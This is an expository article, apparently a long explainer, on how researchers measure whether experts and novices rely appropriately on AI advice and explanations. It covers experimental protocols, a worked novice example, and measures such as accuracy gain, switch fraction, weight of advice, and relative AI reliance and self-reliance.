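# Measuring whether experts and novices rely appropriately on AI explanations

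## How experiments record a person's judgment before and after AI advice

Appropriate reliance on AI means following an AI system's answer when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human-computer interaction study this by asking people questions with known answers, such as whether a hotel review is fake or whether an X-ray shows a particular abnormality. At some point the participants see the AI system's answer, and often its reasons. The researchers test whether seeing the reasons helps people judge the AI's answer, and whether that help depends on their expertise.

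*AI advice* is the answer the system recommends, with or without reasons. An *explanation* is whatever appears on the screen to justify that answer, such as written reasoning steps, highlighted words or a marked region of an image. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a correct answer can come with a faulty explanation, and a wrong answer with a sound one. A person's *baseline accuracy* is the share of questions they answer correctly without AI advice. Expertise *moderates* the effect of explanations when the size or direction of that effect differs between experts and novices, for example when explanations help novices more than experts, or help one group and mislead the other.

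To claim moderation, researchers have to know how each group performs with the AI and how it would have performed without it. The second is harder to determine because someone who has already seen a question can't come to it fresh again.

### One trial in two stages

Most researchers use a *two-stage protocol*, in which a person answers, sees the AI's advice, and then may revise the answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran it online with 200 people. Each person judged 16 hotel reviews, some genuine and some made up by paid workers. For each review, participants read the plain text, classified it as genuine or fake, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction, and half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it most. Participants could keep or change their first answer, and they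 rated their confidence again. They were not told during the 16 reviews whether their answers were right.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a binary prediction about a person from a profile and received the AI's reasons as text. Before giving their final answer, they had to identify the features the AI had highlighted, which at least checks that they read the explanation.

Psychologists used this format, known as the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from one another before it was used with AI. It is now standard. Raees and Papangelis count 20 experiments that ask in two or more steps and only 4 that show the advice from the start (some did both). The format is attractive because it records the first answer, the advice and the final answer for every question. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024)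 add that the first answer lets researchers work out how well someone could have done by combining their own judgment with the AI's in the best possible way, and compare the actual result with that benchmark.

### The eight possible outcomes

Since the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, each question has eight possible outcomes. Suppose a novice answers 400 yes/no questions and gets 240 right, a baseline accuracy of 60%. The AI gets 320 right, or 80%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is just as likely to be right on the questions the novice gets wrong as on the others. Both are therefore right on 192 questions (80% of 240), only the AI on 128, only the novice on 48, and neither on 32. After seeing the advice, the novice switches to the AI's answer on 64 of the 128 questions that only the AI got right and on 12 of the 48 that only the novice got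 right, and keeps every other answer.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What the person did | Novice's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a right answer that the AI confirmed | 192 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Dropped a right answer although the AI confirmed it | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 36 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 12 |
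| Wrong | Right | Right | Took over the AI's right answer | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Kept a wrong answer against right advice | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Found the right answer although the AI was wrong too | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Stayed wrong along with the AI | 32 |

Nearly all the evidence about reliance is in the middle four rows, where the novice and the AI disagree at first. The 192 questions in the top row provide almost no evidence, because the record would look the same whether the novice weighed the advice carefully or didn't read it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out the rows in which the AI confirms the first answer, and build their two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, from the other four. Under an older convention that Raees and Papangelis describe, the bottom row counts as overreliance because the person ended up with the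 AI's wrong answer, even though the novice gave those 32 wrong answers before seeing any advice.

The example simplifies real data in two ways. First, it uses yes/no questions, where two wrong answers must be the same. With five options, a person and an AI can both be wrong and still disagree, and a switch from one wrong answer to another is counted in the bottom row with the cases where nothing changed. Second, it assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, note that the decisions of real AI systems correlate to some degree with people's, and that experiments with simulated AI miss this. Shared errors leave fewer questions in the informative rows. If the novice were wrong on all 80 questions that the AI gets wrong, no question would show whether the novice can resist bad advice.

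### Advice from the start

In the *concurrent protocol*, the question and the advice appear together, and the person answers once. Suppose the novice gave exactly the same final answers under this protocol. On the 80 questions where the AI was wrong, a researcher would count 44 wrong answers and 36 right ones. The AI misled the novice in only 12 of the 44 cases, and the novice would have made the other 32 mistakes alone. A researcher could not separate the two groups from these data, and might attribute all 44 mistakes to the AI.

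A final answer that matches wrong AI advice doesn't necessarily show that the person followed the advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, participants answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted them. The final answer matched a wrong prediction in 2.82% of those trials. In 1.92% of trials, the participant had made the same mistake unaided and so never saw the prediction. Participants switched to the AI's wrong answer in only the remaining 0.9%. In the concurrent condition, where participants saw the prediction before answering, 2.12% of final answers matched wrong advice. Without an initial answer, there is no way to tell how many of those mistakes participants would have made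 unaided.

A concurrent experiment can still have a baseline, but it must come from other people or other questions. Kokje and colleagues gave each participant 40 face pairs without AI. In the larger part of the data analysed in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), 107 radiologists each read 30 chest X-ray cases with AI and 30 others without. These designs can compare average performance with and without AI, but they can't show whether AI changed a person's answer to a particular question. Someone who is right on 70% of questions alone and 75% with AI may have corrected a few errors and added none, or corrected many and added nearly as many.

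In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) use the concurrent protocol, which doesn't ask for a first answer before showing the AI's advice, for two reasons. Outside the laboratory, many people see the AI's recommendation before they have made a decision of their own. Asking for a first answer may also change the second, because people *anchor* on the answer they have committed to and adjust it too little.

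### Anchoring on the AI and on oneself

Both protocols carry a risk of anchoring, either on the AI's answer when advice is concurrent or on the person's own first answer in the two-stage protocol. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's inferences from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The two-stage group changed 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses, and revised only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI.

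Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the concurrent group and 89% in the two-stage group. That gap is small, but most findings were absent from most X-rays, and readers could easily agree with the AI on those. When the AI flagged a finding, concurrent readers also reported it 71% of the time and two-stage readers 65%. The concurrent group's extra agreement doesn't seem to have depended much on whether the AI was right. On the findings where experts were least likely to disagree about the correct answer, the concurrent group was more accurate than the two-stage group when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few readers, though, the second difference is about the size of its standard error.

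Other studies with two-stage answers provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave slightly more weight to their own first judgment than to the AI's in their final estimates. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that participants in their hotel-review experiment accepted less correct advice because they anchored on their first answers.

Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, found something close to the reverse. They gave 130 people two five-option puzzles that tempt most of us into a quick wrong answer. People without AI got 33% right, and people who could consult ChatGPT's answers from the start got 49%. A third group got 38% working alone, then 67% once they could consult the same answers. Part of the reason is that the third group asked for more advice. Participants had to request it by choosing a ready-made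 prompt, and this group used 1.33 prompts each, against 0.63 among those who had AI from the start. Apparently a first attempt made people keener on help. But the AI was always right, so paying more attention to it could only improve their scores, and the experiment did not test whether a first answer protects anyone from bad advice.

Kokje and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between showing advice from the start and showing it after a first answer that conflicted with it. So the protocol can shift results in either direction or hardly at all, probably depending on the task and on whether people must ask for the advice. This makes studies hard to compare. If radiologists in one study rarely revise a provisional diagnosis and lay people in another readily follow concurrent advice, the difference may reflect expertise, or only when the advice appeared.

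### No AI, the answer alone, the answer with an explanation

An experiment on explanations needs three conditions: no AI, the AI's answer alone, and the AI's answer with an explanation. The difference between the first two is the effect of advice, and the difference between the last two is the *explanation effect*. Comparing only the first and third conditions combines these effects, so the difference can be large even if the explanation does nothing. For example, the invented novice would go from 240 right answers to 320 by copying the AI on every question without reading its reasoning.

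In a two-stage experiment, participants' first answers can serve as the condition without AI. They are an imperfect substitute because people may fix or introduce some errors when they see a question again, even without advice. Measuring how many requires a separate group that answers twice without advice.

Schemmer and colleagues' experiment shows the value of a comparison group that sees only the AI's answer. Participants in that group ended 1.56 percentage points below the accuracy of their own first answers, while those who also saw highlighted words ended 2.45 points above theirs. The difference of about four points is statistically significant. Without the answer-only group, the experiment would have recorded only a small gain from explained advice. The final accuracies, 53.94% and 56.30%, do not differ significantly. The group with explanations had started 1.65 points lower by chance,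 which accounts for that much of the four-point difference. Whether explanations helped here therefore depends on whether one measures the change in accuracy or the final accuracy.

Many experiments lack one of the three conditions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared 199 people across a condition without AI, two ordinary ways of presenting explained advice, and three designs that push people to think before they accept the advice. Those three designs reduced overreliance. Because no condition gave the AI's answer without an explanation, the experiment measures the effect of adding the push to explained advice, but not the effect of the explanation itself. The comparison condition can also contain more than an answer. Steyvers and Kumar describe a study in which it included the AI's stated confidence, and highlighting the influential features brought no improvement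 over that. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a meta-study in which explanations brought no significant gain in accuracy in most experiments.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers sort people into experts and novices in at least three ways: by credentials such as a job title or specialist training, by years of experience, and by measured accuracy on the task. The same person can count as an expert by one measure and a novice by another. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against relying on reputation or on the quality of someone's reasoning alone. Their example is an astrologer whose reasoning is consistent, even eloquent, but unrelated to performance. They treat superior, reproducible performance as part of expertise.

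Medical studies have a milder version of this problem. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* groups mammogram readers in Singapore by career grade. Without AI, junior residents were 75.8% accurate, senior residents 76.1% and consultants 82.3%. The two resident grades barely differed, so the three grades do not correspond to three levels of skill. *Stuck on Suggestions* measures expertise by years of professional experience. Yu and colleagues record years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and each radiologist's measured error without AI, and test each separately.

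In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. They are novices by credential, though some will be much better at the task than others. On some tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, people in general do only slightly better than chance.

For questions about reliance, measured accuracy is the most direct of the three measures, since what matters is whether a person can tell a right answer from a wrong one on these questions. The invented novice is a novice in this sense, with 60% on the 400 questions, and an expert would have a higher baseline on the same set. Measuring accuracy usefully takes many questions. On the two puzzles in Hussein Keke and colleagues' experiment, a person can only score 0, 50 or 100%, so luck would strongly affect who was classed as an expert or a novice. Groups sorted by baseline accuracy also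 differ, before anyone has read an explanation, in how many errors the AI can correct and how many right answers it can spoil.

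## Accuracy gain, agreement and switching

*Accuracy gain* is a person's accuracy with AI advice minus their baseline accuracy. The novice goes from 60% alone to 73% with advice (292 of the 400 questions), a gain of 13 percentage points, or 22% relative to the baseline. Percentage points are safer for comparing people of different skill, because the same number of extra correct answers produces a smaller relative gain when the baseline is higher.

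Many experiments report only final accuracy. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported how often final decisions were correct, but only about five measured how much the advice changed that rate.

### Going along with the AI

Other measures track how often people go along with the AI, whether or not it is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used two of them in an experiment where 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions, first alone and then with advice. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

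The novice's final answers match the AI's on 300 of the 400 questions, an agreement fraction of 75%. But 224 of those answers, 192 right and 32 wrong, already matched before the novice saw any advice. Only the other 76 matches are due to the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, object to measuring reliance by agreement for this reason. The switch fraction avoids this problem by leaving out the 224 questions. The novice switches to the AI's answer on 76 of the remaining 176, or 43%.

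The switch fraction has a smaller sample because it counts only questions on which the participant initially disagreed with the AI. He et al. gave the questions in batches of six, so a participant who disagreed on three of them could only score 0, 33, 67 or 100% for that batch. Averages over many participants are steadier, but individual scores based on so few questions are too coarse for ranking people.

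Neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction depends on whether the AI was right. Suppose the novice had still switched 76 times but in the worst cases, giving up all 48 answers that only the novice had right and accepting just 28 of the AI's 128 useful corrections. Agreement would still be 75% and switching 43%, but accuracy would have fallen by 5 percentage points. If all 76 switches had been useful corrections, accuracy would have risen by 19 points.

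He and colleagues therefore also computed *accuracy with initial disagreement*, the share of disagreements that end in a right answer. The novice gets 100 of 176 right, or 57%. Keeping every first answer would have given 27%, and copying the AI every time would have given 73%. This measure takes correctness into account, but someone can score well on it by deferring to a good AI without reading anything.

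### Numerical answers

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the advice. *Weight of advice* is the distance they move toward the AI's number, divided by the distance between their first estimate and that number. Suppose someone values a used car at €10,000, sees an AI estimate of €14,000 and settles on €11,000. They moved €1,000 out of a possible €4,000, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

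The ratio becomes unstable when the two estimates start close together. If the person's first figure is €13,900, raising it by €200 gives a weight of 2, and if the first figure is exactly €14,000, the weight is undefined. Like the switch fraction, weight of advice measures influence, not benefit. If the car is worth €9,000, the person in the example has moved in the wrong direction.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that weight of advice can be used for numerical estimates, but agreement and switching can't. They doubt that any of these measures suits open-ended conversation with a language model, where someone may accept the model's argument and still reject its recommendation. The same problem can arise in a simple experiment with written explanations. A participant may learn something from one step of the explanation that gives them better grounds for their first answer. Because they keep that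 answer, the switch fraction doesn't capture the explanation's influence.

### The parts of an accuracy gain

For yes/no questions, the accuracy gain can be calculated exactly from four numbers if people change an answer only when the AI disagrees with it. This assumption is close to true. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) excluded cases where the participant's initial answer matched the AI's, because participants almost always kept those answers.

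Before the advice, the person is right on two kinds of question: those that both get right and those that only the person gets right. After it, the person is still right on all of the first kind. They keep some of the second kind and lose the rest to wrong advice. They also add some of the questions that only the AI got right. Subtracting the "before" total from the "after" total removes the questions that both got right, and leaves:

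**gain = (share where only the AI is right × RAIR) − (share where only the person is right × (1 − RSR))**

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person accepts the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their own answer when only they are right. Only the AI is right on 32% of the novice's questions, and the novice accepts half of those corrections, which adds 16 points to accuracy. Only the novice is right on another 12%, and the novice gives up a quarter of those answers, which loses 3 points and leaves the gain of 13. The formula also holds with more than two options, as long as people either keep their answer or take the AI's.

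The two shares are fixed before the person sees any advice, and they limit how much the person's response to it can change accuracy. The novice could gain at most 32 points and lose at most 12. An accuracy gain therefore depends both on how the person responds to advice and on which questions the person and the AI each got wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and people accepted its answer in 34% of those. It disagreed and was wrong in 13% of cases, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those. Accepting corrections therefore raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points and accepting errors lowered it by 2.6, for a net gain of about 4.5. If people had also accepted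 the corrections they turned down, accuracy would have risen by another 14 points, so they lost far more accuracy by refusing good advice than by accepting bad advice.

These figures are approximate. Berger and colleagues also estimated accuracy with and without advice directly, and those estimates imply a gain closer to 3 points. The difference may arise because only five of the ten datasets have the same people judging the same cases with and without advice.

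### Following more often and choosing better

Two people can reach the same final accuracy through very different behavior. Schoeffer and colleagues' framework accounts for this in yes/no tasks where the advice is visible from the start. It separates the *quantity* of reliance (the share of AI recommendations a person follows) from its *quality* (how well the person chooses which ones to follow).

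Their running example is an AI that is right 70% of the time. Two people who each follow seven of its ten recommendations rely on it equally often, but their accuracy can differ. One might follow the seven right recommendations and override the three wrong ones, for an accuracy of 100%. The other might follow all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, for an accuracy of 40%.

A person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones follows both at the same rate. If that rate is 50%, they follow half of the 70% that are right and override half of the 30% that are wrong. On a yes/no question, overriding a wrong answer gives the right one, so their accuracy is 35% + 15% = 50%. If they follow 90%, it is 63% + 3% = 66%. Their accuracy is always 30% plus 0.4 times the share of advice they follow, so it rises to 70% as they follow more, even though they have not become better at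 judging the advice.

An explanation could produce this increase just by being persuasive. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation for people who otherwise follow half of the AI's advice at random and are right 50% of the time. With the first kind, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they follow 90% and override only correct advice. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would rate the two explanations equally.

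One measure of reliance quality takes the lowest and highest accuracy possible at a given rate of following the AI's advice and scores where the person falls between them, from 0 to 1. Scores need careful interpretation because indiscriminate following does not always earn the same score. For an earlier experiment in which people followed 85.9% of the advice of an AI that was right about 67% of the time, the measure gives 0.29, compared with 0.53 for another experiment. Part of that difference has nothing to do with the participants' judgment, since following at random would have scored about 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second.

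People's own knowledge of the task can make their reliance on the AI look more discerning than it is. Before seeing any advice, the novice's answers already match 60% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, which in a concurrent experiment would look like a modest ability to tell good advice from bad. If the AI is right 80% of the time, following it indiscriminately at the novice's initial rate of agreement gives an accuracy of 53.6%. The novice's accuracy is 6.4 points above that figure before the advice and 8 points above the corresponding figure afterwards, so most of the apparent quality of reliance was present before the novice saw any advice.

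Two-stage data make it possible to compare a person's gain with what indiscriminate switching would produce. If a person switches at the same rate whether the AI is right or wrong, the gain is that rate times the difference between the AI's accuracy and the person's own. With the novice's switch fraction of 43% and an accuracy difference of 20 points, indiscriminate switching would yield 0.43 × 20, or 8.6 points. The novice gained 13, so about a third of the gain came from choosing the right moments to switch. The same calculation shows that following the AI more often helps only if the AI is more accurate than the person, not merely better than a coin toss. If the AI is less accurate, indiscriminate switching lowers the person's accuracy, and a persuasive explanation does harm.

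### Used cars and advice in parts

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which following advice and judging it differed in this way. The participants were 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were professionals. They judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, using listings with photographs and specifications such as mileage and registration year. Three car experts had decided the correct answers in advance. The AI, GPT-5.1, assessed each car separately from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. The combined assessment served as the advice.

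The researchers assigned 60 people to each of four conditions. One group saw only the combined advice. Another also saw the separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. A third saw the combined advice with a short written explanation, and the last saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. The advice was right on exactly 75% of the cars in every condition. Participants saw the advice alongside the listing and answered once.

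| What participants saw | Followed the AI | Followed when it was right | Followed when it was wrong | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice | 64.9% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Combined advice and separate verdicts | 70.0% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| Combined advice with explanation | 68.9% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 74.1% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

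Mishra and colleagues call the last column appropriate reliance, though it is just accuracy. It rises by a statistically significant 5.1 points from the first condition to the last. But people followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the gap between those two rates grew only from 11.6 to 12.8 points. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, each extra point of indiscriminate following adds half a point of accuracy. People in the last condition followed the AI 9.2 points more often than people in the first, which by itself would add 4.6 points. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from people following the AI more often, rather than from getting better at telling good advice from bad.

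Explanations on their own raised accuracy by 2.9 points, which was significant on the planned one-sided test (p = .025). Participants followed right advice 4.7 points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often. The difference between these two increases is well within what chance could produce; if real, it would be a small improvement in judgment. Showing the separate verdicts raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not significant.

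Seeing the separate verdicts made almost no difference when they conflicted. When they agreed, seeing them raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether its verdicts agreed or not. Participants seem to have taken two assessments by the same model as independent confirmation.

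The experiment cannot firmly rule out better judgment because each person saw only four cars on which the AI was wrong. The rates for wrong advice are therefore much less precise than those for right advice, and the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in catching errors. It also had no condition without AI, so it can compare four ways of presenting advice but cannot give an accuracy gain for any of them.

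### Overreliance and underreliance in final answers

Experiments like this one record only final answers, and researchers often summarize such data as overreliance and underreliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes the traditional usage, in which accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance and rejecting a right one is underreliance. *Final-answer overreliance* is the share of wrong final answers among the questions the AI got wrong. *Final-answer underreliance* is the share of wrong final answers among the questions the AI got right. The novice's overreliance by this measure is 55% (44 of 80), and the novice's underreliance is 20% (64 of 320).

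Together the two rates account for every mistake in the final answers, so they break down accuracy conveniently. They are less suitable as measures of reliance because neither would be zero without the AI. The novice had already made 32 of the 44 mistakes counted as final-answer overreliance before seeing the advice, so that rate would have been 40% without any AI. The advice raised it by 15 points, and only this increase reflects reliance. Likewise, the novice alone would have been wrong on 128 of the 320 questions that the AI gets right, so the advice cut underreliance from 40% to 20%. When the person's and the AI's errors are independent, both rates start at the person's own error rate, so a less accurate person starts with more "overreliance" before the AI has had any influence.

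Other researchers use "overreliance" for narrower behavior. Srinivasan and Thomason count only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, finds that teams were misled in 1.7% of the cases in which they were right at first. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the term to a person's overall behavior, so someone overrelies if they follow a larger share of the advice than is right. The same novice gets very different results under these definitions.

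| Definition of overreliance | Novice's result |
|---|---|
| Wrong final answers, among all questions the AI got wrong | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| Switches to wrong advice, among disagreements in which the AI was wrong | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Switches from right to wrong, among all right first answers | 12 of 240 (5%) |
| Following more of the advice than is right | No: follows 75%, and 80% is right |

The choice of measure can reverse which fault appears larger. Measured by final answers, the novice's overreliance is 55% and underreliance is 20%. If only initial disagreements count, overreliance is 25% and underreliance is 50%, because the novice rejected 64 of the AI's 128 useful corrections. A designer who trusted the final-answer figures might add warnings to make the novice more skeptical, when the novice mostly needs to accept more good advice.

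Even the narrower rates have to be read together. Srinivasan and Thomason asked doctors to make diagnoses with a simulated AI and to rate their trust in it after each case. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise. Distrust made the doctors reject more right diagnoses as well as more wrong ones, so their response to the wrong ones alone is not evidence that it made them more discerning.

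## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To tell stubbornness from judgment, Schemmer and colleagues measure how people respond to right advice and to wrong advice separately, and report the results as a pair. The two measures are the relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) that appear in the formula for accuracy gain:

**RAIR = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers where the AI was right**

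**RSR = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers where the AI was wrong**

The novice's RAIR is 64/128, or 0.50, and the novice's RSR is 36/48, or 0.75.

Each ratio compares two of the eight possible outcomes. RAIR compares adopting the AI's right answer, which Schemmer and colleagues call correct AI reliance, with keeping a wrong answer (incorrect self-reliance). RSR compares keeping a right answer (correct self-reliance) with giving it up for wrong advice (incorrect AI reliance).

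The ratios leave out the other four outcomes, in which the person and the AI agree at first. If the person then keeps their answer, we can't tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If they change it, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that this should be called "reliance". *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how skewed AI advice interacts with people's neglect of base rates, also leaves out cases of initial agreement.

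### Reading the two ratios together

Schemmer and colleagues plot RAIR on the horizontal axis and RSR on the vertical. Someone who resolves every disagreement correctly scores 1 on both, which is the top right corner. They don't expect anyone to reach it, because some AI errors are random and give the person no sign that the answer is wrong. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse.

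A straight line between those two corners contains everyone who switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. A person who switches in 30% of all disagreements, without regard to the advice, accepts 30% of the useful corrections and keeps 70% of the right answers. The novice, at 0.50 and 0.75, is above the line, having accepted half of the right advice and a quarter of the wrong advice. (Signal detection measures separate this kind of judgment from general willingness to switch more carefully.)

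Either ratio alone can badly mislead. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment in which 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions with AI support. Their average RSR was 86% and their average RAIR was 10%, so they gave up 14% of their right answers to wrong advice and accepted only 10% of the AI's useful corrections. They kept their right answers because they kept nearly all their answers, so the high RSR doesn't show that they were good at spotting bad advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten report RAIR and nine report RSR, so at least one reports RAIR without RSR.

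Even together, RAIR and RSR don't determine a person's final accuracy, because neither ratio shows how many questions it is based on. Ten more points of RAIR would correct about 13 more of the novice's answers, while ten more points of RSR would preserve only about 5 more correct ones. If the novice had always switched to the AI's answer, RSR would have been 0 but accuracy would have been 80%, higher than the 73% the novice reached. He and colleagues also report accuracy with initial disagreement, which is the average of RAIR and RSR weighted by the number of questions behind each. The novice's 57% is closer to RAIR because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

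### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Their AI was right on 86% of reviews in general, but they chose 16 reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, so that participants had plenty of wrong advice to resist. The 200 participants, recruited on the online platform Prolific, earned a 12-cent bonus for each correct decision. They practiced on two reviews with feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. The researchers removed one person who failed a check. Of the rest, 100 saw only the AI's advice, and 99 also saw highlighted words, marked to show how strongly and in which direction each word influenced the prediction.

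| | Advice alone | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept right answers against wrong advice (RSR) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accepted wrong advice (100% − RSR) | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.56 points | +2.45 points |

The difference in RAIR is borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the difference in RSR is far from significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlighting reduced underreliance and left people's resistance to wrong advice roughly unchanged.

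People who saw the advice alone accepted 29.6% of right advice (their RAIR) and 28.1% of wrong advice, which puts them almost exactly on the line of indiscriminate switching. The paper also takes their RSR of 71.9% as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice, but the similar acceptance rates suggest otherwise.

### Better judgment or more following

The highlighted words could have raised RAIR by helping people judge the advice or just by making them follow it more. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the second can't explain the increase, because following the advice more would also have reduced RSR significantly.

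This doesn't follow, because a fall that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Their test result implies a standard error of about 4 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall in RSR of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. If the highlighting had only made people 9.3 points more likely to switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, RSR would have fallen by 9.3 points, which is just inside that range. An earlier pretest by the same team had shown signs of a lower RSR with explanations.

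A direct test would compare the two increases. Acceptance of right advice rose by 9.3 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 2.4, a difference of about 7. If the two rates varied independently from person to person, the standard error of that difference would be about 6 points, and chance could easily produce it. They probably don't, since people who accept a lot of right advice tend to accept a lot of wrong advice too. That would make the estimate more precise, but how much more can't be calculated from the published averages. Mishra and colleagues ran such a test on their used-car data and found no significant difference (p = .387).

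Schemmer and colleagues' accuracy figures support their claim better. The AI was right on only 50% of the reviews and participants alone on about 55%, so following it more often without judgment should have made them less accurate. People who saw the advice alone switched in about 29% of disagreements. Indiscriminate switching at that rate would have lowered their accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and it fell by 1.56. People who saw the highlighting switched more often. Indiscriminate switching at their rate would have lowered their accuracy by a little over a point, but it rose by 2.45. The two groups' changes in accuracy differ significantly (p = 0.02).

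So the highlighting probably helped people choose, though perhaps by less than the accuracy figures suggest. The group that saw it happened to start from a slightly lower baseline, which left more room to improve. Assuming that people's errors were independent of the AI's, the formula for accuracy gain gives only 0.7 points for the group's RAIR and RSR.

Participants who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, which suggests that trust made them more willing to switch to the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. Highlighting had no detectable effect on trust, which is further but weak evidence that highlighting did not work by making participants follow the AI more often.

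### The same rise in RAIR with a large fall in RSR

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell) used RAIR and RSR to compare several kinds of explanation. In the study, 274 people identified the birds in 12 photographs, with advice from an AI that was right on 7 of them. One group saw the advice alone. Others also saw the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI, similar pictures from its training data, or those pictures with the influential parts marked.

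| What participants saw | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 41.1% | 88.8% | 7.2 points |
| Advice with influential parts marked | 33.1% | 83.7% | 4.1 points |
| Advice with similar pictures | 49.0% | 79.3% | 7.3 points |
| Advice with marked similar pictures | 50.4% | 72.7% | 5.5 points |

When people saw marked similar pictures, their RAIR was 9.3 points higher than with advice alone, the same increase as in the hotel-review experiment. But their RSR was 16 points lower, and their accuracy improved less than it did without an explanation. This explanation ranked first on RAIR and last on RSR, so a researcher who reported only one of the measures would have missed the conflict. Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any of the explanations improved any kind of reliance, and they associate the similar pictures with more acceptance of wrong advice.

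Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) also depend on how researchers combine participants' answers. Suppose two participants each make one mistake that the AI could correct, and only the second accepts the correction. Pooling their answers gives an RAIR of 1/2. If the second participant instead makes two such mistakes and accepts both corrections, the pooled RAIR rises to 2/3, even though both participants respond to corrections as before. Pooling therefore gives weaker participants more weight in RAIR and stronger participants more weight in RSR.

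Casolin and colleagues compute the ratios for each person and average them. If a participant has no qualifying cases, the ratio is 0/0, and the researchers set it to 50%. They regard this as neutral, but it is above the average RAIR of people who saw only the advice and far below that group's average RSR. Averaging by person also gives someone with one qualifying case as much weight as someone with six, even though ratios from so few cases are unstable. This averaging may be why the ratios and the accuracy figures in the hotel-review experiment aren't quite consistent.

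### Dominance measures

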